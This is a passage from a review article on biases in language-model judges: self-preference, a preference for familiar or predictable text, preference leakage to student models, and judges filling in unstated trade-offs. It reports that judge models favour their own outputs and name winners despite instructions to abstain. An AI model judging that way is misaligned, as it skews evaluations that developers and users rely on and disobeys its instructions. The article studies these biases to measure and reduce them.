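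Labelling a selection "your own" rather than "another language model" raised its scores on all four criteria, by between 0.29 and 0.57 points. The actual author made no significant difference, and the label had the same effect whether it was true or false. A model's own selections averaged 4.92 when labelled "your own" and 4.50 when labelled "another language model", while other models' selections averaged 4.91 and 4.48.

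All ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled "your own" than when it was labelled as someone else's. Compared with their scores without labels, six raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as someone else's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised scores under "your own" but did not reliably lower them under the other label, while GPT-5.5 reliably changed its scores only for work labelled as someone else's, which it marked down. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but by less under "your own".

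To test whether the effect was limited to story constraints, the team repeated the experiment on 90 research proposals, after another model had rewritten them in a uniform style. On a 10-point scale, the label "your own" raised the overall score by 0.196 points, novelty by 0.244 and excitement by 0.206, but lowered feasibility by 0.116. Simple self-preference doesn't readily explain the lower feasibility score. The label may instead evoke expectations about language models' ideas, for instance that they are exciting and hard to carry out, though the experiment didn't test this.

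In practice, few judges see a label as explicit as "your own selection". The nearest equivalent is when a model revises its own draft over several rounds and can tell from the conversation that it wrote the draft. The label effect is a reason to have a fresh copy of the model, which hasn't seen the conversation, grade the draft instead.

### Self-preference in ordinary text

Story constraints are an unusual thing to judge, and two other studies found clear differences in how models treat their own text and others'. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) controlled for quality by pairing equally good answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 questions, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answer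 against equally good rivals, with each pair shown in both orders.

Their measure is

β = PIR − Null-PIR

PIR is the share of these pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders. For Null-PIR, the judge compares equally good answers by two other models. The team designates one model as the target and counts how often the judge picks its answer in both orders. β is PIR minus Null-PIR. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest β, at 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229, which means it tended to pick the other model's answer. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three had a β close to zero.

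The subtraction doesn't seem to remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, though Yang and colleagues intend it to remove these along with position bias. By their definition, each pair of outside answers enters the baseline twice, with each answer as the target in turn. The judge can consistently prefer only one of the two, so Null-PIR is half the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict stays the same when the order changes. That corrects for judges whose verdicts change with the order, but a judge that likes bullet points and also writes in them will still get a positive β, even if it would like another model's bullet points just as much.

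A β near zero can also be uninformative. Llama-3.2-3B had the most neutral score, −0.001, but it almost never gave the same verdict in both orders of the answers. When one answer was clearly better, it picked that answer only 51 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues rightly advise checking whether a judge can tell good answers from bad ones before calling it fair.

As a remedy, they had the judge choose between the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and let the majority of the five decide. This reduced β by an average of 31.5 per cent across the four models they tested. LongCat's β fell by 69.9 per cent, so the other three must have improved far less on average. The procedure makes it harder for one attractive feature to decide the verdict. It also prevents the judge from choosing how much weight to give each quality, since all five count equally.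 Asking a judge to reason before its verdict is less dependable. It sometimes increased β, and when Roytburg and colleagues tried it with their own baseline, it reduced self-preference in some models but increased it in several Qwen models.

Ansari and colleagues instead kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. Their main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the average rank an answer gets from the seven other judges minus the rank it gets from the model that wrote it. If the others place an answer fifth on average and that model places it third, the bias is 2. Writing good answers does not make a strong model look biased, because the other judges rank those answers highly too.

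All eight judges placed their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average:

| Judge | Competing answers it ranked below its own | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | +0.65 |
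| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | +0.32 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's figures imply that it ranked its own answers between first and second on average, while the other judges ranked them between fourth and fifth. Opus 5 had much less room to favour itself, because the other judges already ranked its answers second on average. Its 0.97 is therefore close to the maximum possible.

The bias was about the same, at 1.26 places, when the judges had no scoring criteria. It was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, when they ranked simulated conversations with patients. Showing the judges the name of the model behind every answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.094 places. This need not contradict the label experiment of Chae and colleagues, because a name is a weaker cue than the words "your own". A model may not recognise its own name, and a name it does recognise also carries a reputation.

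The two blind results are harder to reconcile, because both studies compare how a judge rates its own work with how other judges rate it. Chae and colleagues found no reliable bonus for a judge's own selections of story constraints, while Ansari and colleagues found that every judge gave its own medical answers a bonus. The studies used different models and tasks, but the most obvious difference is that medical answers are written text, with a style, length and way of citing evidence that the judge might produce itself. Ansari and colleagues therefore describe the bias as an affinity for a model's own output rather than recognition of it. Judges from the same family as the model that wrote the answer showed almost the same bias, 1.27 places, though that average includes models judging their own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) avoids this overlap by using judges that never score their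 own outputs.

### Favouring oneself and applying one's own values

A model can also favour its own answers because the same priorities shaped both the answer and the verdict. Take the business plan again, and suppose that the judge itself wrote the gentle Response B. It now has to judge as the plan's author, who wants bluntness, and it picks B anyway. It may be favouring its own work, or it may be giving gentleness the weight it always gives it. The pair can't tell the two apart. To separate them, a researcher could have the judge model write a blunt answer and another model write a gentle one:

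| Answers to compare | A judge that favours its own work picks | A judge that favours gentleness picks |
|---|---|---|
| Its own gentle answer and another model's blunt one | The gentle one | The gentle one |
| Its own blunt answer and another model's gentle one | The blunt one | The gentle one |

None of the experiments above made this comparison from an assigned standpoint. Ansari and colleagues came closest, since they told their judges to act as expert US doctors. Rankings of the same answers by real doctors would show whether GPT-5.6 Sol or the other judges depart from the doctors' standpoint. The doctors' review is still incomplete, so for now the only evidence of bias is that the models disagree.

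There is little evidence that judges favour their own outputs because they want their developers to do well. Betley and colleagues count that wish as a value, so a judge that raised its own scores for that reason would be letting its values affect its verdicts. But the labels that changed scores in Chae and colleagues' experiment didn't mention any company, and nine of the 20 models in Yang and colleagues' study leaned toward their competitors.

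A judge without self-preference can still let its values affect its verdicts. Suppose a judge prefers gentle answers no matter who wrote them. If it is told to judge for an author who wants bluntness, it will get every pair of a gentle and a blunt answer wrong. The evaluator quality baseline would show no self-preference, because the judge likes other models' gentle answers as much as its own and the difference is zero. The baseline subtracts any tendency that affects the judge's own answers and other models' answers equally. This removes the effect of guessing on hard questions, as Roytburg and colleagues intended, but also the effect of any value that the judge applies consistently.

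## Do judges favour text like their own?

A judge may rank its own answers highly because it favours their style, in which case it should also favour that style in other models' answers. Roytburg and colleagues' baseline would cancel out this preference, so testing for it requires measuring how close a text is to what the judge would have written.

### Predictable text

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the ones before it. Perplexity turns these probabilities into one number for the whole text:

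perplexity = exp(−mean log-probability per token)

If one answer has a mean log-probability of −1.0 and another has −1.5, their perplexities are about 2.7 and 4.5. It is as if the model had to pick each token from 2.7 equally likely candidates in the first answer and from 4.5 in the second. The first answer is therefore more predictable to that model, though the second might be more predictable to another model.

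Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges favour text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. For each of six open models, they grouped pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena by the difference in perplexity, then compared the model's choices in each group with the human votes. Four of the six favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, as did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models the team added later.

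The team then compared pairs that included the judge's own answer with pairs that didn't. For the same difference in perplexity, the same four judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers. All six models' answers were, on average, more predictable to the model that wrote them, so a judge that favours predictable text could favour its own answers even if it can't recognise them.

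Most of these models were weak even in 2024, and GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference, is missing from the perplexity analysis because the team couldn't obtain its probabilities. GPT-4 agreed with human voters 94.5 per cent of the time when they preferred its answer to a rival's, but only 42.5 per cent of the time when they preferred the rival's. In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items, and GPT-3.5 gave one, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings. The human voter preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

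Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have judged answers by how well they followed its own policies. If so, its verdicts would reflect a trained value rather than a preference for predictable text. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because training a model to state its limits, for example, also makes such statements more predictable to it.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) follows judges through the stages of their own training and reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. This is some evidence that a judge's preferences can't simply be inferred from the way it writes.

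### Familiarity or recognition?

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. Another possible explanation is that they favour text that is familiar to them. One can test between the two by comparing the judge's own text with other authors' text that is equally predictable to it. The judge should still favour its own text if recognition matters, but not if only familiarity does.

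*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) made this comparison with nine open models as judges. It reports a ratio that exceeds 1 when judges favour their own outputs. Among the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable, the ratio was 1.48 on a coding benchmark and 1.03 on a medical one. Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to explain the preference in coding, although a quarter is broad enough that the judges' own outputs may still have been more predictable than the others in it.

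In the same study, the coding ratio rose to 1.88 for outputs that the judge correctly identified as its own. The judge may have identified them as its own because it already rated them highly. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) found that models often claim authorship of whichever text they consider better. They identified their own text almost perfectly when the other text came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one.

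Another approach is to reword the judge's own answer and see whether the verdict changes. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) gave judges multiple-choice questions about long passages, along with the judge's own answer and a rival model's, each with reasons. They focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right. When another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, judges recognised their own answers less often and chose the correct rival more often. Mistral Small's accuracy on these cases rose from 26.8 to 33.5 per cent, and Kimi K2's from 28.8 to 32.2 per cent.

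The synonyms don't seem to have worked by making the answers worse. Human raters saw no difference in quality across 500 examples, and the same edits had much less effect on judges comparing two other models' answers.

Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose, as did the judge's recognition of its own answers. With the difference in style gone, the judge apparently chose the answer whose content it agreed with. This counts against a simple version of the familiarity account, which predicts that putting the rival's answer into the judge's words would help the rival. A broader version could survive, because a judge that would answer B itself may find an argument for C hard to predict in any wording. Mahbub and Feng tested recognition rather than perplexity, so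 their results don't settle this.

A further test pitted a judge's preference for its own style against its belief about the answer. The judge wrote a justification for the rival's correct option, and the rival wrote one for the judge's incorrect option. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option, which now came with their own text, while the two weaker judges became less likely to choose it.

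It is uncertain how much of the original preference was self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the basic set-up with three judges, applying their own baseline, and two showed no excess preference for their own answers. The third, Llama 4 Scout, still showed one, but it fell from 35.3 points to 6.5.

### Students, parents and relatives

Many developers train a new model, called the student, on text written by an existing model. The student picks up some of the older model's habits, and the older model may reward those habits if it then judges the student. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, named this effect after the way preferences pass through the training data. This effect differs from leakage as defined earlier because the judge has no assigned standpoint to depart from.

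The team had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against each other. They did this with two student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, using versions without post-training so that the students wouldn't already have learned another assistant's habits.

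To separate bias from quality, the team compared two judges' verdicts on the same two students:

PLS = ½ × [(W<sub>ii</sub> − M<sub>i</sub>) / M<sub>i</sub> + (W<sub>jj</sub> − M<sub>j</sub>) / M<sub>j</sub>]

PLS is the preference leakage score. W<sub>ii</sub> is the win rate that judge i gives its own student, and M<sub>i</sub> is the average of the win rates that judges i and j give that student. W<sub>jj</sub> and M<sub>j</sub> are the equivalent figures for judge j and its student. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a win rate of 55.1 per cent against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 36.8 per cent. The average is 45.95 per cent, and GPT-4o's figure is 19.9 per cent above it. Gemini gave its own student 63.2 per cent, 16.9 per cent above the average for that student. The score is the mean of 19.9 and 16.9 per cent, which is 18.4 per cent.

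If one student were simply better, both judges would favour it and the score would be zero. A positive score shows that each judge leans toward its own student relative to the other judge, but it does not show which judge is further from a fair verdict. To find that out, the team had three people compare answers to 100 questions. Gemini favoured its students most relative to these human votes, and Llama least.

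Averaged over two benchmarks, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6 per cent with Mistral students and 27.9 per cent with Qwen students. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero with both, so the effect isn't universal. The team also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with Mistral students:

| Model that wrote the student's training data | Average score |
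|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, given the same prompts again | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, given new prompts | 22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's family and series | 8.9% |
| A model from the judge's family but a different series | 2.8% |

The bias survived almost intact when it passed through an intermediate model. Belonging to the same family mattered much less, especially across series.

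When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did no better than guessing, so recognition is unlikely to explain their preference for those answers. A small classifier trained for the purpose could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4 per cent of the time. The answers therefore carried traces of the original model, and judges could favour those traces without identifying their source.

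Some of the traces were stylistic. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. Neutralising the format had a similar effect. For Llama and Gemini, either change lowered the score less, from 18.8 to about 14.5 per cent. Much of the bias remained, perhaps because the rewriting was incomplete or because the students had also learned what to include in an answer.

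Telling the judge to be impartial and look only at content didn't reduce the bias. In a separate test with human-labelled answers, Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred a related student's answer than wrongly rejected one. The difference was 17.8 points with the ordinary prompt and 18.3 with the added instruction. Correcting the verdicts afterwards, using the bias measured on similar examples, reduced the difference to 7.3.

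*Who Judges Matters* directly links judges' preference for text like their own to predictability. In the study, judges from four model families compared answers by models from the same four families. Each family's answers got more support from its own judge than from the other three, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. Controlling for quality with human verdicts didn't weaken the effect.

Text from a judge's own model family was also more predictable to that judge. Its mean log-probability was −0.69 per token, against −1.38 for text from other families, or perplexities of about 2 and 4. When the researchers controlled for this difference, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family shrank by 61 per cent. They don't claim that predictability caused 61 per cent of the bias, since a third factor could make text both more predictable and more likely to be favoured. Establishing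 a cause would require varying predictability while keeping quality fixed.

Judges of images and text show a similar pattern. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and then score all the captions, which produced about 1.3 million scores. They adjusted the average scores for each judge's strictness and the spread of its scores, then for how well each model's captions did across all judges. The adjusted scores show whether a judge rates a model's captions higher than the other judges do.

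By this measure, all 12 models favoured their own captions, whether or not the judges also saw captions written by people. The four models built on Qwen gave one another above-average ratings in 9 of 12 cases. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models that had inherited parts of its training. But the adjusted numbers are relative, and a single extreme rating can distort them. Qwen2.5-VL's self-preference score rose from 0.49 to 0.93 when Koyama and colleagues left out LLaVA-1.5, which had rated it unusually low. The study covers only captions, and the team couldn't determine whether shared training data or similar design caused the preferences.

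### When the user wants unfamiliar text

A user may want terse answers with plenty of slang and firm opinions. Few assistant models write like that by default, so a judge model will probably find such answers harder to predict than polite, balanced ones. If it favours predictable text, it may reject the answers this user would choose.

Familiarity could overturn a verdict even if the judge gives the right weight to directness, caution and everything else the user cares about. In the earlier business plan example, the blunt Response A won by 0.4 under the author's weights. Suppose that A is also slangy and has a mean log-probability of −1.5, while B has −1.0, and that the judge adds the difference to A's margin. The margin becomes 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and B wins. These numbers are invented for illustration. Whether to call this effect leakage depends on its cause. A general liking for predictable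 text is more of a habit than a value, whereas a belief that assistants ought to sound measured is a value.

No published study appears to have measured this effect directly. The experiments on familiarity and related models asked judges which answer was better, not which one a user with unusual tastes would prefer. Two other papers come close. One of them, *Rejected Dialects* (2025), reports that reward models are biased against African American Language compared with White Mainstream English. But those models were not assigned a standpoint, and the bias could come from prejudice in the human ratings used to train them as well as from unfamiliarity.

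*APM* (2026) tests whether models can adapt their style to a user. Because a judge might reward long or formal answers whatever the user wants, *APM* has the judge rate only how strongly an answer shows each quality, and a formula applies the user's preferences. The formula assigns those preferences at random, so formality, for example, is as likely to count against an answer as for it. The judge's bias then cancels out on average for any system that ignores the user. This makes the benchmark fairer, but it doesn't measure the bias or remove it for a particular user who dislikes formality.

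Perplexity depends on everything that comes before the text, including the instructions. A prompt that describes a user who loves slang may therefore make a slangy answer more predictable to the judge, which would reduce the problem. A researcher could check this by measuring the answer's perplexity with and without the description. To test whether any remaining unfamiliarity affects the verdict, the researcher could write two versions of the slangy answer that the user likes equally but that differ in how predictable the judge finds them, then have the judge compare each with the same polite answer.

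A judge that favours familiar text may sometimes be right to do so, because familiar style is often good style and very improbable text is often incoherent. But *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites earlier research in which the quality of generated text fell when it was too predictable as well as when it was too improbable. Agreement with human raters doesn't fully settle whether a judge is rewarding quality or familiarity, because the raters whose choices train these models also tend to favour familiar text.

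In some cases, judge models clearly favour a style more than people do. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. On 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57 per cent of the time on average, while four of the five judge models chose it between 73 and 97 per cent. The human sample is small, but the gap is too wide for readability alone to explain.

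The objection doesn't matter when the assigned standpoint already determines how style should count. If the user has asked for slang, or has regularly chosen it, picking the polite answer is wrong even if most readers would call it better written. Likewise, if the rubric excludes tone, most readers' preference about tone shouldn't affect the verdict. But if the judge knows nothing about the user's taste in style, what most readers like is a reasonable guess, and a preference for familiar style may make the verdict more accurate.

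## When the standpoint leaves the trade-offs open

In the business plan example, if the rubric asks for both candour and tact but doesn't weight them, a judge can apply every criterion and still pick the gentle Response B because of its own default priorities.

### The same observations, different winners

*JudgeProfile* tests whether judges that agree on how two responses differ still choose different winners. For each of 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets, 21 judge models chose the better response and compared the two on 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth, specificity and factual accuracy. The attribute questions asked only which response had more of the attribute, so a judge could call a response wordier without counting that for or against it. Each judge answered every question separately, with the responses shown in both orders, for a total of 182.7 million calls.

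The researchers counted an attribute comparison only if the judge named the same response in both orders. They left out two small Qwen models that chose whichever response came second about 80 per cent of the time. Pairs of the remaining 19 judges agreed on 91.9 per cent of attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and on 85.9 per cent when they chose different winners. For one pair of responses about home workouts, eight judges preferred A and eleven preferred B. But all 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insight found A more insightful.

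The figure of 85.9 per cent makes perception look more uniform than it is, because it covers only the comparisons on which both judges were consistent, about 22 per cent of the total. When the researchers used each judge's first answer instead, judges that picked different winners agreed on 69.5 per cent of attribute comparisons, and the judges as a whole agreed on attributes no more often than on winners. Agreement also varied by attribute. In an analysis of all 21 judges, those that picked different winners agreed about harmfulness 91.5 per cent of the time, but about factual accuracy only 64.2 per cent.

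Judges therefore assess some attributes differently, including whether an answer is right. But these differences don't seem to explain every disagreement over the winner. When two judges had consistent answers on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5 per cent of the time.

People can disagree in the same way. Seven human raters looked at 21 pairs on which the models had disagreed. They agreed on the winner in 57.6 per cent of comparisons and on the attributes in 92.8 per cent. The researchers had selected the pairs and attributes, so the figures don't show how common the pattern is.

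### Estimating a judge's weights

To estimate how much each attribute counts for a judge, *JudgeProfile* fits a logistic model that predicts the judge's overall choices from its own attribute comparisons:

Pr(judge picks A) ≈ σ(b + w · d)

Each entry in d is +1 if the judge found more of that attribute in A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if it gave no consistent answer. w is the list of weights, and b measures any general lean toward A. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) turns the total into a probability. Fitting means finding the weights that best reproduce the judge's choices.

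As an invented example, suppose a judge's weights are 1.2 for directness and 2.0 for warmth, and b is zero. If A is more direct and B is warmer, the total is 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8, and the judge picks A with probability about 0.31.

The weights of different judges had a mean correlation of 0.609. Estimation error alone would make them differ somewhat, but in a simulation where every judge had the same true weights, the mean correlation was 0.944. Each judge's weights were also stable. Fitting them separately on two halves of the data gave reliabilities between 0.911 and 0.986.

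Judges might still get different weights because they compare the responses' attributes differently. To test this, the researchers refitted all the models using the majority's attribute comparisons instead of each judge's own. The mean correlation between judges was then 0.575, and the predictions were almost as accurate as before (82.0 per cent against 82.2). In the refitted models, Gemma-3-27B gave empathy more weight than correctness, while Gemma-4-31B gave following instructions more weight than correctness.

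These weights are probably the most detailed estimate so far of judges' default priorities, but they describe behaviour rather than internal computation, which may not involve adding up weighted attributes. A judge may favour warmth when a user is grieving and ignore it when a user wants code, in which case a single weight for warmth is only an average. Many of the attributes also overlap, such as depth and level of detail, so the fit may credit one with the other's influence on verdicts.

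### When the criteria determine a winner

Different priorities matter only when the instructions leave room for them. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give an exact test for this. Let x list how much better A is than B on each criterion, with negative numbers where B is better. Let W be the set of all weightings that the rubric permits. Each weighting w in W gives A a margin of w · x, and the smallest and largest of these margins form an interval:

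[min w · x, max w · x]

If the whole interval is above zero, A wins under every permitted weighting, so the specification supports a verdict for A. If the whole interval is below zero, the specification supports a verdict for B. If the interval includes zero, the rubric doesn't determine a winner.

In the paper's example, a user asks how to get to campus. Response A mentions walking and the bus and compares them, while Response B briefly recommends one. The rubric has four criteria and no weights, so it permits both of the weightings shown here:

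| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Under the first weighting, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30, a margin of +0.40. Under the second, B wins by the same amount. If these are the most extreme weightings allowed, the interval runs from −0.40 to +0.40, and neither verdict has support.

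The rubric could settle this without exact weights. If s is the combined weight of the two criteria that A meets, the other two share 1 − s, and A's margin is s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1, so A wins whenever s is above 0.5. The rubric's writer would only have to add that naming options and costs matters more, taken together, than brevity and a clear choice. No weights are needed when one response is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, because it wins under any weighting that gives every criterion some weight. Pan and colleagues call this dominance.

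Silent value completion occurs when a judge names a winner that the criteria don't determine and doesn't state the premise it added. The term describes the verdict, whatever the judge intended. A judge that picks A and explains that it gave cost more weight than brevity has also added a premise, but the user can see it and object.

Silent value completion is also leakage only if the assigned standpoint includes a view on the trade-off. Suppose the rubric for the business plan is meant to represent its author's views, and its author would put directness first. A judge that fills the gap with its own preference for gentleness then goes against the author's implied preference, which is leakage. But a university department may have listed its marking criteria without deciding how to weigh them. The verdict then contradicts no preference, but the judge has made the department's decision for it,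 and the department may not notice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the similar problem with open words "normative smuggling".

### Naming a winner anyway

Pan and colleagues built the benchmark TradeoffBench to test whether judges recognise an open trade-off. It contains simple questions, such as whether 66 or 11 is larger, with answers that pass or fail on correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. A program checks every answer, so the true scores are known.

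In the main test, the judges saw only a list of five entries, not the responses themselves. Each entry recorded whether response A had the advantage, response B had it, or the two were equal. The prompt told the judges to name a winner only if one response dominated, to return "equal" if all five entries were equal, and to return "underdetermined" if each response had some advantage. It expressly ruled out weights, priorities and majority votes.

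Six models, run without step-by-step reasoning, made no mistakes on the 2,566 pairs with a dominant response or the 289 equal pairs. On the 1,345 conflicts, where they should never have named a winner, Mistral-Small-24B named one in 8.85 per cent of cases and GLM-4-9B in 81.12 per cent, with the other four in between.

The prompt had told the judges to abstain, so in giving these verdicts they disobeyed an instruction as well as settling trade-offs that the standpoint left open. Most users do not tell a judge to abstain. When the team showed the six models the actual answers and asked which was better overall, with a tie allowed, the models named a winner in 97 to 100 per cent of the 849 conflicts in that comparison.

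Reasoning almost eliminated the mistakes on bare lists. The team gave three models every possible list of five entries, in three formats and both orders, with three runs each. The models named an unsupported winner in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts with reasoning on, compared with 2,075 with it off. In one of the two failures with reasoning on, the model overlooked an entry. In the other, it acknowledged a four-to-one conflict but still named the majority's choice.

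Applying the rule to real text is harder, because the judge must work out the scores itself. Qwen3-8B with reasoning named a winner in 84 of 400 conflicts when it had to read the answers. GPT-6.1-sol, the strongest model in the study, did so in none.

But a judge model can't work out a weight that the rubric omits, however well it reasons. When the team removed the rule and left the trade-offs open, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 176 of the same 400 conflicts, although its own reported scores showed a conflict every time. In 119 cases (29.8 per cent of all the conflicts), it declared no premise for its choice. The model was free to explain itself and to answer "underdetermined", and it gave that answer 220 times. The instruction may not account for the whole change, because the output format also differed. Under the explicit rule, the model returned only a verdict.

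### Counting criteria or applying values?

An unsupported verdict need not express a trained value. Pan and colleagues repeated the main test with responses A and B swapped. Only about a quarter of the unsupported verdicts (577 of 2,233) favoured the same response in both orders. GLM-4-9B chose whichever response came first in both orders on 766 pairs, which accounts for most of its high score. Mistral-Small-24B never chose the same response in both orders.

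All 577 stable choices went to the response that won on more criteria. When the criteria split evenly, none of the models made a stable choice. No single entry in the list matched more than 441 of the stable choices, so the models weren't simply following one favoured place in the list.

A majority rule is still an added premise, because it gives every criterion equal weight. If A wins on four criteria and B on one, equal weights of 0.2 give A a margin of 0.6. If B's criterion counts for 0.6 and the others for 0.1 each, A's margin is −0.2 and B wins. But the premise is hardly a moral one here, because the lists didn't name the criteria and the models couldn't have known whether they were trading correctness against brevity or the reverse.

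A habit of counting seems to explain the equal weighting better than a principle of fairness, which would be closer to a value in the sense of Betley and colleagues. A judge committed to that principle should apply it consistently, but these models followed the majority in some conflicts, abstained in others and often changed their verdict when the order changed.

GPT-6.1-sol, which read the actual answers, showed a similar pattern when the trade-offs were open:

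| Criteria won by each response | Conflicts shown | Share in which it named a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 148 | 5.4% |
| 2 against 2 | 24 | 8.3% |
| 2 against 1 | 156 | 66.0% |
| 3 against 2 | 6 | 83.3% |
| 3 against 1 | 42 | 83.3% |
| 4 against 1 | 24 | 95.8% |

Whenever the split was uneven and the judge model named a winner, it sided with the majority. It declared a premise in 52 verdicts, and in 33 of them the premise was some form of counting.

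If a judge counts criteria, whoever writes the rubric can unintentionally change the winner by how they divide the criteria. Suppose a rubric for the business plan asks for directness, specific criticism and tact. Response A wins on the first two and B on the third, so a counting judge picks A. If the rubric instead asks for directness, politeness and encouragement, B wins two to one. A judge that values gentleness would pick B both times. Splitting and merging criteria would help show whether a judge is counting them or acting on a value.

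TradeoffBench's required words and length limits give a judge few chances to apply moral values. The team also used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of ordinary chatbot responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. GPT-6.1-sol judged 73 pairs on which all four had agreed about every criterion. When the standpoint left the trade-offs open, it reported a conflict in 37 cases and named a winner in 36 of them. It stated its premise in 29 of those 36, left it out in six and was ambiguous in one. Trained values can affect verdicts more here, because the judge can identify that it may be giving up some helpfulness for less harm. Counting which criterion won when the criteria were evenly split would show whether the judge consistently favoured one of them.

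The weights in *JudgeProfile* are better evidence that judges do more than count attributes. A judge that only counted would weight all attributes about equally, but the fitted weights differed greatly between attributes and remained stable within each judge. Those judges chose winners without being given a list of criteria. Judges may count when a prompt presents the criteria as a checklist, and rely more on their own priorities when it doesn't.

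### Learning the weights from examples

If a judge's observations are sound but it weighs them wrongly for the task, one remedy is to keep the observations and replace the weights. *JudgeProfile* calls this reweighting. The judge compares the two responses on the 87 attributes as before, and a separate calculation turns the comparisons into a verdict. The researchers learned the weights for each of the 17 datasets from three quarters of its labels and tested them on the rest. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48 to 71.97 per cent, and all 21 judges improved. The average gain was 3.99 points without one dataset, where clear differences in style made the labels unusually easy to predict.

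They also compared reweighting with two common alternatives on four judges. Fine-tuning trained the judge itself on the same labels. Rubric prompting named the six attributes with the largest learned weights and told the judge to use them as criteria. The figures show the percentage of verdicts that matched the labels:

| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
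| No adaptation | 63.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Rubric with six attributes | 66.8 | 68.1 | 73.3 | 68.1 |
| Reweighting, same six attributes | 68.6 | 70.9 | 73.3 | 70.7 |
| Fine-tuning, 256 labels per dataset | 65.7 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 64.8 |
| Reweighting, 256 labels per dataset | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 70.2 |
| Fine-tuning, all training labels | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 68.5 |
| Reweighting, all training labels | 69.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 72.0 |

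Reweighting works better when labels are scarce, because it only has to learn the priorities. When all the labels were used, fine-tuning did better on three of the four judges, perhaps because it can also change what a judge detects or make its priorities vary with the question.

The rubric helped every judge, but it listed the important attributes without giving their weights. A judge can therefore agree with a standpoint more often without coming closer to its priorities. With Qwen3.5-4B, agreement rose by three points, while the similarity between the weights fitted to the judge's verdicts and the target's weights fell slightly, from 58.9 per cent to 54.2.

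Reweighting also has limits for representing a particular standpoint. Choosing the wordier response matches 79 per cent of the labels in one dataset and 27 per cent in another, so weights learned for one target can be wrong for another. The method needs examples of the target's choices, and a new user may have supplied none. It was tested on whole datasets, whose labels came from many people, from other models or from answer keys. Even after adaptation, more than a quarter of the verdicts were wrong.

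### Declaring a premise or abstaining

Without examples, someone can state the missing trade-off as a rule. Pan and colleagues tested this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared chatbots on four criteria (task performance, communication style, interaction, and trust, ethics and safety) and named an overall winner. A program, not a judge model, applied each rule to the people's own scores, so any error had to come from the rule or from inconsistency in the ratings.

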